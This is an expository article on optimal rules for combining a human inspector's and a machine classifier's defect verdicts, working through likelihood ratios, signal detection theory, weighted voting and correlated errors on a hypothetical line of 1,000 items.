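# Combining human and machine judgements in sequential inspection: when to defer to the more reliable party

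## The inspection task and the two kinds of error

Inspection means examining items to sort the defective ones from the sound ones. The items may be machined parts, suitcases on an X-ray belt, medical images, or decisions that somebody else has already made. Here, an inspector gives each item one of two verdicts, flagging it as defective or passing it. Many operations now have two inspectors for the same stream of items, a person and a classifier, which is a program that flags or passes each item based on an image or some other measurement of it. Both make mistakes. Usually one makes fewer, and whoever runs the operation must then decide what to do with the other's verdicts.

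The inspectors give their verdicts before anyone knows whether a part is defective, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. A defective part that both inspectors pass may be discovered months later, when it breaks, but usually nobody learns that a scrapped part was sound. The line manager therefore has to act on the verdicts and any record of how often each inspector is wrong.

*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, a 2017 panel paper by Drury and other specialists in industrial and security inspection, puts the typical error rate of human inspectors at 20% to 30%, a figure that goes back to 1975. On very simple accept-or-reject tasks, the rate can fall to about one error in a thousand. Most tasks are harder because the inspector must first find the suspicious mark and then judge whether it is bad enough to matter. Inspectors are least likely to do well at the search.

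An inspector can make two kinds of error: a miss, which is passing a defective item, and a false alarm, which is flagging a sound one. Statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and a miss a type II error. A miss lets a bad part into the product or a weapon onto the aircraft, while a false alarm leads to scrap, rework or a delayed passenger. See and colleagues report that human inspectors miss much more often than they raise false alarms. This makes most sense as a claim about rates, because even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than misses when sound items far outnumber defective ones.

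### Two meanings of "sequential"

Writers on inspection use "sequential" in two senses. It can mean inspecting one item after another, as in *Optimal Inspection Policy in Sequential Screening*, a 1991 operations research note in which an inspector works through a production lot and decides after each item whether to inspect another or reject the rest uninspected. It can also mean inspecting the same item several times, as in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013), in which an algorithm accumulates a human operator's fallible yes-or-no judgements of the same region until they reach the accuracy the user wants.

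Some operations are sequential in both senses, such as the one in *Optimal Human–Machine Teaming for a Sequential Inspection Operation* (2016), where a drone flies over a series of objects and may return to one for a second look under better viewing conditions. The distinction matters because evidence accumulates differently. A second look at a part provides more evidence about whether that part is defective, while a look at the next part provides almost none about the previous one, except as a hint about how common defects are.

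### A line of 1,000 items

In a hypothetical inspection line of 1,000 items, 100 are defective. The prevalence, the share of items that are actually defective, is 10%. A human and a machine each examine every item once.

Two numbers describe each inspector. The hit rate is the probability that the inspector flags a defective item, and one minus the hit rate is the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the inspector flags a sound item. Let the human have a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and let the machine have 0.90 and 0.05. Crossing the verdicts with the truth gives a small table of counts known as a confusion matrix, here with one pair of columns for each inspector:

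| | Human flags | Human passes | Machine flags | Machine passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 defective items | 80 hits | 20 misses | 90 hits | 10 misses |
| 900 sound items | 90 false alarms | 810 correct passes | 45 false alarms | 855 correct passes |

These are expected counts, and a real batch would scatter around them. Working alone, the human makes 110 errors and the machine makes 55.

The rates are invented but plausible. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, See uses the industry average hit rate of 80% as her benchmark for human inspectors. *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (2021) cites machines that detect up to 98% of defects with about 2% false alarms. That is a best case from a 2012 review, so it is neither typical nor current, and the machine on this line is deliberately less accurate.

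In the table, the machine's false-alarm rate is 5%, yet a third of its flags are false (45 out of 135). The first figure is a share of the sound items and the second is a share of the flags. People often confuse the two, partly because their names are so similar. Weather forecasters call the second one the "false alarm ratio", and Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, warns readers not to confuse it with the false-alarm rate.

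### From a verdict to a probability

The manager wants to know how likely a flagged item is to be defective. Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities in light of evidence, gives the answer, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that an item is defective are the probability that it is defective divided by the probability that it is sound. With 100 defective items and 900 sound ones, the odds before inspection are 1 to 9.

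A verdict multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the verdict is when the item is defective than when it is sound:

odds after the verdict = odds before × likelihood ratio of the verdict

For a flag the likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For a pass it is the miss rate divided by one minus the false-alarm rate. On this line that gives:

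| Verdict | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a defect afterwards | Probability of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human flags | 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| Human passes | 0.20 / 0.90 ≈ 0.22 | 2 to 81 | 2.4% |
| Machine flags | 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Machine passes | 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.11 | 2 to 171 | 1.2% |

The confusion matrix gives the same answers by counting (of the human's 170 flags, 80 are right, which is 47%). The odds form has the advantage of separating the inspector's accuracy from the line's defect rate. Suppose prevalence drops to 1% and the machine's two rates stay the same. Its flag still multiplies the odds by 18, but the odds now start at 1 to 99, so a flagged item has only a 15% chance of being defective. A second inspector's verdict can also be included by multiplying the odds again, under conditions that need some care.

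The diagnostic odds ratio is the likelihood ratio of an inspector's flag divided by the likelihood ratio of the same inspector's pass. It measures how far apart the two verdicts push the odds. The ratio is 36 for the human and 171 for the machine, compared with 1 for an inspector who guessed.

Passing a defective item (a miss) rarely costs the same as rejecting a sound one (a false alarm), so the decision to reject depends on these costs as well as on the probability of a defect. The cost ratio, *r*, is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Rejecting an item has the lower expected cost when the odds of a defect exceed 1/*r*. If a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, the manager should reject any item whose odds of being defective are better than 1 to 5. The odds are above this threshold when either inspector flags an item and well below it when either passes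 one, so it makes sense to follow whichever inspector is on duty.

An inspector's verdict doesn't always change the decision. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, an item should be rejected only if the odds that it is defective are at least even, and for an item the human flags they are 8 to 9. A manager who had only the human's verdicts and wanted the fewest errors would do better to pass everything, which makes 100 errors instead of 110. Once a miss costs more than about 40 times as much as a false alarm, even the items that the human passes are too risky to ship. The human's verdict alone can therefore change the decision only when a miss costs between about 1.1 and 40.5 times as much as a false alarm. For the machine's verdict, the range is 0.5 to 85.5.

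### Ability and caution

Hit rate alone is a poor measure of an inspector's skill, because anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything. Signal detection theory distinguishes between an inspector's ability to tell defective items from sound ones and the amount of evidence the inspector requires before flagging an item.

The theory places each item on a single scale of evidence, say how much a mark on the surface looks like a crack. Sound items form one bell curve on this scale and defective items form another, further up, and the two overlap. The inspector flags every item above some cut-off point, the criterion. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). If the curves have the same width, both quantities follow from the two rates:

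d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, and c gives the position of the criterion, with zero halfway between the peaks and higher values meaning more reluctance to flag. The human inspector has a d′ of about 2.1 and the machine about 2.9. Their criteria are nearly the same (0.22 and 0.18), so they differ almost entirely in ability.

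If the human needs less evidence to call an item defective and d′ stays fixed, the hit rate can rise to 0.90, level with the machine's, but the false-alarm rate rises to 0.20. On the 1,000 items, that means 10 misses and 180 false alarms. If the human instead needs more evidence, and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.03, the hit rate falls to about 0.60, which means 40 misses and 27 false alarms. Total errors drop from 110 to 67, but the human finds a quarter fewer defects. In both cases, the human's ability to tell a crack from a scratch stays the same. A manager can often cause this kind of change with an instruction or a different penalty for misses, whereas raising d′ takes something like training, better light or a better image.

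The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters for interpreting a falling hit rate, as happens when people watch for rare targets for a long time. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a loss of sensitivity lowers the hit rate and raises the false-alarm rate, while a more cautious criterion lowers both. The false-alarm rate therefore distinguishes the two. If it is close to zero from the start, it has no room to fall, and nobody can tell whether the inspector has become less able to see targets or more reluctant to report them.

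Rarity alone can shift a person's criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for targets that were present either about half the time or in no more than 30% of cases. When targets were rare, people demanded far more evidence before reporting one, and the criterion shifted by 1.80 standard deviations on average. Sensitivity changed by 0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. The direction of the criterion shift looks solid, but its size is probably somewhat inflated, since the smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign of selective publication.

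The human's rates of 0.80 and 0.10 on the inspection line therefore apply to a prevalence of 10%. Holding them fixed as prevalence changes simplifies the arithmetic but describes people poorly. Someone who scores 0.80 on a test set in which half the items are defective will probably score lower on the line.

The same two quantities apply to inspecting an AI system's outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat a person overseeing such a system as an inspector looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs, with a sensitivity to errors and a bias towards or against reporting them. They add that, for unfairness, somebody must first choose the standard that makes an output defective, which is seldom a concern in factories.

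### What "more reliable" can mean

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of reliability when defects are rare. The classic example is from 1884, when Sergeant John Finley published twice-daily forecasts of whether tornadoes would form in eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, lists the counts: 28 tornadoes forecast, 23 missed, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. His accuracy was 96.6%, but a critic named Gilbert pointed out the same year that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

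Finley's forecasts were still far from worthless. Stephenson calculates an odds ratio of 45 for them, a little above the human's 36 on the inspection line. (CAWCR mistakenly reads the 45 as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit, but 72 of the 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms.) A forecaster who always answers "no tornado" has no skill and scores highly only because tornadoes are rare.

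The inspection line has the same problem. Passing all 1,000 items is 90% accurate, compared with 89% for the human. When fewer than about 5% of items are defective, passing everything is also more accurate than the machine.

Comparing the two error rates directly, instead of accuracy, works as long as one inspector is better on both. The machine on this line makes half as many misses and half as many false alarms as the human, so it does better at every prevalence and every cost ratio. The human can equally be the better inspector. In an experiment in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), the decision procedure given to the human had a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, against 81% and 18% for the automation. The experimenters deliberately gave the automation a cruder version of the same procedure to produce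 this difference.

Often neither inspector is better on both kinds of error. See had 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex examine 140 precision parts, and they rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the acceptable ones. On the line of 1,000 items, an inspector with those rates would make 15 misses and 315 false alarms, against 20 and 90 for the human already there. The newcomer would catch five more defects but raise 225 more false alarms, and has a much lower d′ (about 1.4). The trade is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 45 times as much as a false alarm. A manager might reasonably accept it for a part in a nuclear weapon, but for a bracket on a garden chair the newcomer is plainly the worse inspector.

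The manager faces no such dilemma in choosing between the human and the machine on the line. If the manager can keep only one, it should be the machine. The human's verdicts may still be useful, since the human may flag some of the ten defective items that the machine passes.

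## How to combine two verdicts on the same item

The machine on the line passes ten defective items. The human would flag about eight of them, if they are no harder for a person to spot than other defects. But the human would also flag about 86 of the 855 sound items that the machine passes. A manager who rejected every item that only the human flags would scrap nearly eleven sound items for every extra defective one caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a miss. The manager can use the same calculation to decide what to do when the machine flags an item and the human passes it.

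### Multiplying the likelihood ratios

The calculation assumes conditional independence, meaning that among items in the same true state, one inspector's verdict carries no information about the other's. The human therefore flags 80% of defective items and 10% of sound ones, whether the machine flags or passes them. The two inspectors still agree on about 85% of all items, because both respond to real defects. The assumption fails if they tend to make the same mistakes, such as overlooking hairline cracks. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) gives a more general rule for that case, which reduces to the one below when the correlations are zero.

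Under conditional independence, the second verdict multiplies the odds just as the first one did:

odds after both verdicts = odds before × likelihood ratio of the human's verdict × likelihood ratio of the machine's verdict

The order makes no difference. The manager should reject the item if the result exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the cost ratio. Two yes-or-no verdicts can combine in four ways, and the 1,000 items divide among them as follows (the half items appear because these are expected counts):

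| Human | Machine | Defective items | Sound items | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds of a defect | Reject if *r* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flags | flags | 72 | 4.5 | 144 | 16 to 1 | 1/16 |
| passes | flags | 18 | 40.5 | 4 | 4 to 9 | 2.25 |
| flags | passes | 8 | 85.5 | 0.84 | 16 to 171 | 10.7 |
| passes | passes | 2 | 769.5 | 0.023 | 4 to 1,539 | 385 |

No other use of the two verdicts has a lower expected cost. The manager can't tell apart the items within a row, so the only choice is what to do with each row. If a row holds *D* defective items and *S* sound ones, passing them all costs *r* × *D* (in units of one false alarm) and rejecting them all costs *S*. Rejecting costs less when *D*/*S* is greater than 1/*r*. The choice in one row doesn't affect the others, so choosing the lower-cost action in each row minimises the total.

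This argument doesn't require independence. The manager needs independence only to calculate the size of each row from the two inspectors' separate error rates. With a long enough record of both verdicts and the truth, the manager could count the items in each row instead.

There are 16 possible rules for turning two verdicts into a decision, since each of the four rows can be set to "pass" or "reject", but only five can be optimal on this line. As the cost ratio rises, the rows switch from "pass" to "reject" in the order of their odds, so the best rule changes from passing everything to both-must-flag, then to following the machine, then to either-may-flag, and finally to rejecting everything. Following the human is never the best rule. Ranking the combinations this way saves a lot of searching when there are more inspectors. In *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, Viswanathan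 and Varshney (1997) report 7,581 possible rules for five sensors, even after excluding those in which an extra flag could turn a rejection into a pass.

*Mixed-Initiative Nested Classification by Optimal Thresholding* (Hyun, Faied and colleagues, 2011) uses the same four products for a machine and a human operator who sort objects into threats and friends. It counts both kinds of error equally, so the threshold is odds of 1. In its model, the operator's accuracy peaks at a moderate workload and falls to guessing when the operator is either idle or fully loaded. An operator who is guessing flags sound and defective items equally often, so both of the operator's likelihood ratios are 1 and the verdict has no effect on the product. An operator's verdict may therefore deserve enough weight to change the outcome in the middle of a shift but none during a rush.

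### The rule as a weighted vote

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The manager rejects the item if

log(odds before) + log(likelihood ratio of the human's verdict) + log(likelihood ratio of the machine's verdict) > −log *r*

Engineers call this the Chair–Varshney rule. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, were interested in surveillance and communications, where several sensors each report a decision to a fusion centre, which combines them. They took the sensors as given and derived the best way to combine their reports. Other fields have since adopted the rule. For example, *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) applies it to algorithms that detect sepsis in newborn babies in intensive care.

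Before inspection, the natural log of the odds that an item is defective is −2.20. A flag from the machine adds 2.89 and a pass subtracts 2.25, while a flag from the human adds 2.08 and a pass subtracts 1.50. At a cost ratio of 5, an item is scrapped if the total exceeds −1.61. If the machine flags an item and the human passes it, the total is −0.81 and the item is scrapped. If the human flags it and the machine passes it, the total is −2.37 and the item ships.

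Each inspector has two weights here, one for a flag and one for a pass, but one is enough. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) rearranges the formula so that a sensor contributes only when it flags, with the weight

log [(1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate) / (miss rate × false-alarm rate)]

A flag is worth the logarithm of the party's diagnostic odds ratio, which is 5.14 points for the machine (log 171) and 3.58 for the human (log 36). The threshold accounts for the passes, the prior odds and the costs, and equals 5.95 − log *r*, where *r* is the cost ratio. When *r* is 5, the threshold is 4.34, so only the machine's flag is enough on its own to reject an item.

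Economists reached much the same rule from a different direction. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, considered a group whose members want the same thing but differ in their ability to identify the right course of action. Suppose that the two options are equally likely to be right, that members judge independently, and that each member is right with some probability *p*, whichever option is correct. The group then maximises its chance of being right by giving each vote a weight of log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. (The engineers' formula gives twice this weight for such a member. The difference is only in the counting, because Nitzan and Paroush score a vote as +1 or −1 and the rearranged engineering formula scores it as 1 or 0.)

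Two years later, in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) added terms for the prior odds and unequal payoffs. Their result is very close to the inspection rule, but it still assumes that each expert is equally accurate in both states of the world. That assumption doesn't hold for the human on the line, who correctly judges 80% of defective items and 90% of sound ones.

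Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, also prove the equal-odds version of the theorem. They acknowledge in a note that they learned only afterwards that the mathematics already existed, and cite Pierce's 1961 doctoral thesis on building reliable digital systems from redundant parts. It is perhaps unsurprising that several fields found the rule separately, since it is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form.

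*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), a survey, limits the claim of optimality to fixed, conditionally independent yes-or-no decisions with known error probabilities, and to the information that those decisions retain. A flag doesn't show whether the inspector was certain or barely leaning that way, so a rule that uses stated confidence can do better. The error probabilities are also not always available in practice, as *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* points out.

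### When the weaker party never changes the outcome

For the voting version of the rule, suppose that half the items are defective and that both kinds of error are equally serious. One inspector is right with probability *p* on defective and sound items alike, and the other is right with a lower probability *q* that is still above 1/2. Let *a* = *p*/(1 − *p*) and *b* = *q*/(1 − *q*), so that *a* > *b* > 1.

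The odds begin at 1 and the threshold is also 1. A flag from the better inspector multiplies the odds by *a* and a pass divides them by *a*. The weaker inspector does the same with *b*. There are four cases:

- Both flag: the odds are *ab*, which is above 1, so the manager rejects the item.
- Both pass: the odds are 1/(*ab*), which is below 1, so the manager passes it.
- Only the better inspector flags: the odds are *a*/*b*, which is above 1, so the manager rejects it.
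- Only the weaker inspector flags: the odds are *b*/*a*, which is below 1, so the manager passes it.

The decision matches the better inspector's verdict every time. Deferring to that inspector is therefore optimal, and the pair is right exactly as often as the better inspector alone.

Suppose one inspector is right 90% of the time and another is right 80% of the time. Out of 100 items, both are right on about 72, only the better one on about 18, only the weaker one on about 8, and neither on about 2. They disagree on about 26 items, and the better inspector is right on about 18 of those. The manager would do better to side with the weaker inspector on the other 8, but can't tell from the two verdicts which ones they are.

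The weaker inspector's verdict still contains information. When the two inspectors agree, the odds that they are right are 36 to 1 (97%), but when they disagree, the odds that the better one is right are only 9 to 4 (69%). Knowing whether they agree would help a manager who could pay for another inspection, but not one who must pass or reject the item now.

If the two inspectors are equally accurate, a disagreement leaves the odds at exactly 1 and the manager may as well toss a coin. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, prove a related result that doesn't require symmetric errors, equal priors or equal costs. They take two sensors with the same hit rate *h* and the same false-alarm rate *f*, and look for the highest hit rate the pair can reach without raising more false alarms than one sensor. The best procedure is to flag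 an item when both sensors flag it and to toss a fair coin when they disagree. The false-alarm rate is then

*f*² + ½ × 2*f*(1 − *f*) = *f*

and the same algebra gives a hit rate of *h*. The second sensor has added nothing.

### Why a third inspector changes this

With only two inspectors, the weaker one would have to outweigh the better one alone to change the decision, but a third inspector may side with the weaker one. In the symmetric case, Nitzan and Paroush show that following the best expert is optimal only if that expert's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others. For three inspectors, this means the group should follow the majority if the product of the two weaker inspectors' odds of being right is larger than the best one's odds. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1984) notes that following the best inspector and following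 the majority are the only two rules worth considering for a group of three, provided the rule treats both options alike.

Shapley and Grofman give an example in which three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. Their odds of being right are 1.22, 1.5 and 2.33. The two weaker members have a combined 1.83, which is less than 2.33, so the best member should decide everything and the group is right 70% of the time (a majority vote would manage 67%). If the weakest member improves from 55% to 65%, the product rises to 2.79 and majority voting becomes optimal, with an accuracy of about 72%. The improved member is still worse than the best one but now has an equal say. (The paper describes its logarithms as natural ones, though nearly all of those it prints are to base 10. The slip is harmless because only the proportions matter.)

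An inspector's weight depends only on that inspector's own accuracy, but the power to change a decision depends on who else is voting. On the inspection line, the human has 3.58 points to the machine's 5.14. In the symmetric two-party case, the human therefore can't change the decision, despite having 70% of the machine's weight.

Two equally accurate helpers can together overrule the best inspector only if the square of each helper's odds of being right exceeds that inspector's odds. If the best inspector is a machine that is right 90% of the time (odds of 9), each helper needs odds above 3, so each must be right more than 75% of the time. If the machine is right 99% of the time, each helper must be right about 91% of the time.

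Thomopoulos and colleagues' result for identical sensors also changes when there are three, because majority voting then reduces both false alarms and misses, as long as each sensor has a false-alarm rate below 50% and a hit rate above 50%. For four sensors, each with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, they calculate that flagging an item when at least two sensors flag it gives a 99.95% hit rate and a 1.4% false-alarm rate.

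The same jump occurs on the inspection line. With one human and a cost ratio of 5, the manager should follow the machine and ignore the human. If a second human joins with the same error rates, and this person's mistakes are independent of everyone else's, the best rule becomes a simple majority. When both humans flag an item that the machine passes, the odds of a defect are about 0.75, well above the threshold of 0.2. When both pass an item that the machine flags, the odds are about 0.1, so the item should ship. The majority rule makes about 7 misses and 17 false alarms, which reduces the total cost from 95 to about 53. The first human saved nothing alone, but adding the second saves about 42 units because two humans who agree can overrule the machine. Two people who had the same training and work under the same lamp are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes, so the real saving would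 probably be smaller.

### The general condition for following the machine

The two-party result assumed symmetric errors, equal priors and equal costs, none of which holds on the line. Without these assumptions, deferring to the better inspector is optimal only over a range of cost ratios, and the diagnostic odds ratios determine the width of that range.

Let *o* be the odds before inspection. Let M⁺ and M⁻ be the likelihood ratios of the machine's flag and pass, and H⁺ and H⁻ those of the human's. Both inspectors are better than guessing, so a flag raises the odds and a pass lowers them. Following the machine is optimal if the manager should reject an item that only the machine flags and pass an item that only the human flags:

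*o* × M⁺ × H⁻ > 1/*r*  and  *o* × M⁻ × H⁺ < 1/*r*

The cases of agreement then take care of themselves, because the human's agreement pushes the odds further in the machine's direction. Solving both inequalities for the cost ratio gives

1/(*o* × M⁺ × H⁻) < *r* < 1/(*o* × M⁻ × H⁺)

Some cost ratio satisfies this only if the lower end is below the upper end, which requires M⁺ × H⁻ > M⁻ × H⁺. Dividing both sides by M⁻ × H⁻ leaves

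M⁺/M⁻ > H⁺/H⁻

The left side is the machine's diagnostic odds ratio and the right side is the human's. The machine's must therefore be larger for there to be a range of cost ratios in which the machine should decide alone. The upper end of that range divided by the lower end is (M⁺ × H⁻)/(M⁻ × H⁺), which is the machine's diagnostic odds ratio divided by the human's.

On the line, the range runs from 2.25 to about 10.7, and the upper end is 171/36, or 4.75, times the lower. In points, the machine decides alone when the threshold lies between the human's 3.58 and the machine's 5.14. If the threshold is lower, either flag is enough, and if it is higher, up to the sum of 8.73, both are required.

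The prior odds shift the range but don't change the ratio between its ends. If prevalence drops from 10% to 1% and the error rates stay the same, the range moves to between about 25 and 118, and the upper end is still 4.75 times the lower. A manager with a cost ratio of 5 should follow the machine at 10% prevalence but require both inspectors to flag an item at 1%. The switch comes when prevalence falls below about 4.8%. If prevalence instead rises above about 19%, either inspector's flag should be enough.

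This is also why a weaker inspector can be useful at equal costs, despite the two-party theorem. If half the items were defective, the range of cost ratios that favours following the machine would run from 0.25 to about 1.19, which includes 1, as in the theorem. With 10% defective, a cost ratio of 1 falls below the range, because most items are sound and a flag from the machine alone is more likely than not to be a false alarm.

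The condition partly answers what "more reliable" means when neither inspector is better on both kinds of error. An inspector can be the better replacement without ever being the one to defer to. Any of the nuclear weapons inspectors in See's experiment would be a better replacement for the line's human at cost ratios above 45, but their diagnostic odds ratio is only about 10.5. If the manager could keep both the human and such a newcomer, the newcomer should not decide alone at any cost ratio. The human should decide alone at cost ratios between about 4.9 and 16.7. Above 16.7, and so also above 45, the manager should reject any item that either of them flags.

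When two inspectors have equal diagnostic odds ratios, the range of cost ratios where deferring to one of them is best shrinks to a single point, and deferring is never better than the best joint rule. For example, if both inspectors are humans with the same rates as the human on the line, both should have to flag an item when the cost ratio is below about 5.1, and one flag should be enough when it is above that.

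Some managers can't put a number on the cost ratio. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes the usual alternative, the Neyman–Pearson rule, which sets a limit on the false-alarm rate and finds the highest hit rate within it. Suppose the limit is the machine's own false-alarm rate of 5%. Following the machine means rejecting the two groups of items with the highest combined likelihood ratios, 144 and 4. The remaining groups have ratios of at most 0.84. To reject items from those groups without exceeding the limit, the manager would have to pass some items from the first two, and would catch fewer defective items overall.

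No way of using the human's verdict can therefore raise the hit rate above 90% without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. In any pair where the machine has the larger diagnostic odds ratio, using the human's verdict can change the mix of errors, and the new mix may well cost the manager less, but it cannot reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

### What each rule costs on the line

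The following table gives the expected errors on 1,000 items and the total cost, in units of one false alarm, at three cost ratios. The cost leaves out the inspectors' wages.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Cost at *r* = 1 | Cost at *r* = 5 | Cost at *r* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Both must flag | 28 | 4.5 | **32.5** | 144.5 | 564.5 |
| Follow the human | 20 | 90 | 110 | 190 | 490 |
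| Follow the machine | 10 | 45 | 55 | **95** | 245 |
| Either may flag | 2 | 130.5 | 132.5 | 140.5 | **170.5** |
| Reject everything | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

At a cost ratio of 1, requiring both flags cuts the machine's 55 errors to 32.5, even though the human alone makes 110. The human clears 40.5 sound items that the machine flagged, but also 18 defective ones. At a cost ratio of 20, the human catches eight of the machine's ten misses, which outweighs the extra 85.5 false alarms.

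At a cost ratio of 5, the human should have no effect on the outcome. Using either the both-must-flag or the either-may-flag rule would raise the cost from 95 to more than 140, and giving the human the final word on every item would raise it to 190.

Outside the table's range, the manager should pass everything if a miss costs less than a sixteenth as much as a false alarm, and reject everything if it costs more than about 385 times as much. In both cases, in Nitzan and Paroush's terms, the priors and payoffs outweigh all the experts together, so there is no point in consulting them. If the machine were the only inspector, it would be worth consulting only when a miss costs between 0.5 and 85.5 times as much as a false alarm, so having both inspectors makes inspection useful over a much wider range of costs.

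The manager doesn't need to know the cost ratio exactly. Neighbouring rules cost the same at the ratio where the best choice changes from one to the other, so a small error near that ratio adds little to the cost. If the true ratio is 2.5 and the manager uses both-must-flag, believing it is 2, the cost is 74.5 instead of 70. But using both-must-flag when the true ratio is 20 costs more than three times as much as the best rule.

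The table leaves out the option of adjusting the machine's criterion, which a manager should probably try before hiring anyone. The comparison so far treats the criterion as fixed, but on many machines it can be changed. Under the bell-curve model, with the machine's d′ held at about 2.9, the best criterion for a cost ratio of 1 gives about 24 misses and 12 false alarms. That is 36 errors without a human, compared with 32.5 for the human and the machine at its original setting. For a cost ratio of 20, the best criterion lowers the machine's cost from 245 to about 188, compared with 170.5 for the original pair. For a cost ratio of 5, the machine's original criterion is already almost optimal.

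Most of what the human seemed to add at cost ratios of 1 and 20 therefore came from correcting a machine whose criterion suited a cost ratio of about 5. The human still adds something, and would presumably add more if the machine's criterion took the human's verdicts into account. Finding that criterion is harder than combining fixed verdicts. Viswanathan and Varshney show that when the designer can adjust both the sensors and the fusion rule, each sensor's best threshold depends on the others', and solving the resulting equations may give only a local optimum.

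## Shared mistakes and degrees of confidence

The calculations so far assumed that the ten defects the machine misses are no harder for the human to spot than the other ninety, but they probably are, because faint cracks and bad lighting make defects harder for both inspectors to see. When the two share mistakes, the human usually catches fewer of the defects the machine misses. The rule for combining verdicts also ignored how confident each inspector was. Taking confidence into account can make the human's judgement useful at cost ratios where the verdict alone did not change the decision.

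### How hard items produce shared mistakes

Suppose that 20 of the 100 defective items have hairline cracks and the other 80 have more obvious defects. The machine misses none of the obvious defects and 10 of the cracks (50%). The human misses 8 of the obvious defects (10%) and 12 of the cracks (60%). The overall hit rates are still 0.90 for the machine and 0.80 for the human.

Suppose also that within each type of defect the two inspectors err independently. All ten of the machine's misses are hairline cracks, so the human misses six of them. Someone who knew only the overall rates would expect the human to miss two. The mixture of easy and hard items makes their mistakes coincide even though neither inspector influences the other. Across the defective items, the correlation between their misses is 0.33.

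To handle this, the manager replaces the product of two likelihood ratios with a single joint one:

odds after both verdicts = odds before × P(this pair of verdicts | defective) / P(this pair of verdicts | sound)

The threshold for rejecting an item is still 1/*r*. The joint ratio is the machine's likelihood ratio multiplied by the human's likelihood ratio *among items that received the same verdict from the machine*. Among items the machine passed, the human flags 4 of the 10 defective ones and 10% of the sound ones, so a human flag that could correct a miss by the machine has a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 8.

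If the false alarms remain independent, the 1,000 items divide as follows:

| Human | Machine | Defective items | Sound items | Reject if *r* exceeds | Same threshold with independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flags | flags | 76 | 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| passes | flags | 14 | 40.5 | 2.9 | 2.25 |
| flags | passes | 4 | 85.5 | 21.4 | 10.7 |
| passes | passes | 6 | 769.5 | 128 | 385 |

When the inspectors share misses, the manager should follow the machine at cost ratios between about 2.9 and 21.4, instead of between 2.25 and 10.7 under independence. At a cost ratio of 20, following the machine alone costs 245. The either-may-flag rule costs 170.5 under independence, but with shared misses it leaves 6 misses and 130.5 false alarms, which cost 250.5, so the manager does slightly better by ignoring the human. An item that both inspectors pass is defective about 0.8% of the time, three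 times as often as under independence.

Shared misses help the both-must-flag rule, though. It loses every defect that either inspector misses, and there are fewer of these when the misses coincide (24 instead of 28). At a cost ratio of 1, this lowers the rule's cost from 32.5 to 28.5. Shared false alarms hurt this rule and help the either-may-flag rule. If the human also flagged 18 of the machine's 45 false alarms, instead of 4.5, the both-must-flag rule would scrap 13.5 more sound items and the either-may-flag rule 13.5 fewer.

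The joint rule needs more data. Four error rates describe the two inspectors under independence, but the joint table needs six probabilities, and the most important ones concern rare events. In a record of 1,000 items, the machine misses only about ten defects, which is too few to tell reliably whether the human catches 40% or 80% of them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Two inspectors can also agree because they rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI read the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor, its flag would add no information. The probability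 would still be 6.5%, and anyone who assumed independence would treat a patient who is very probably healthy.

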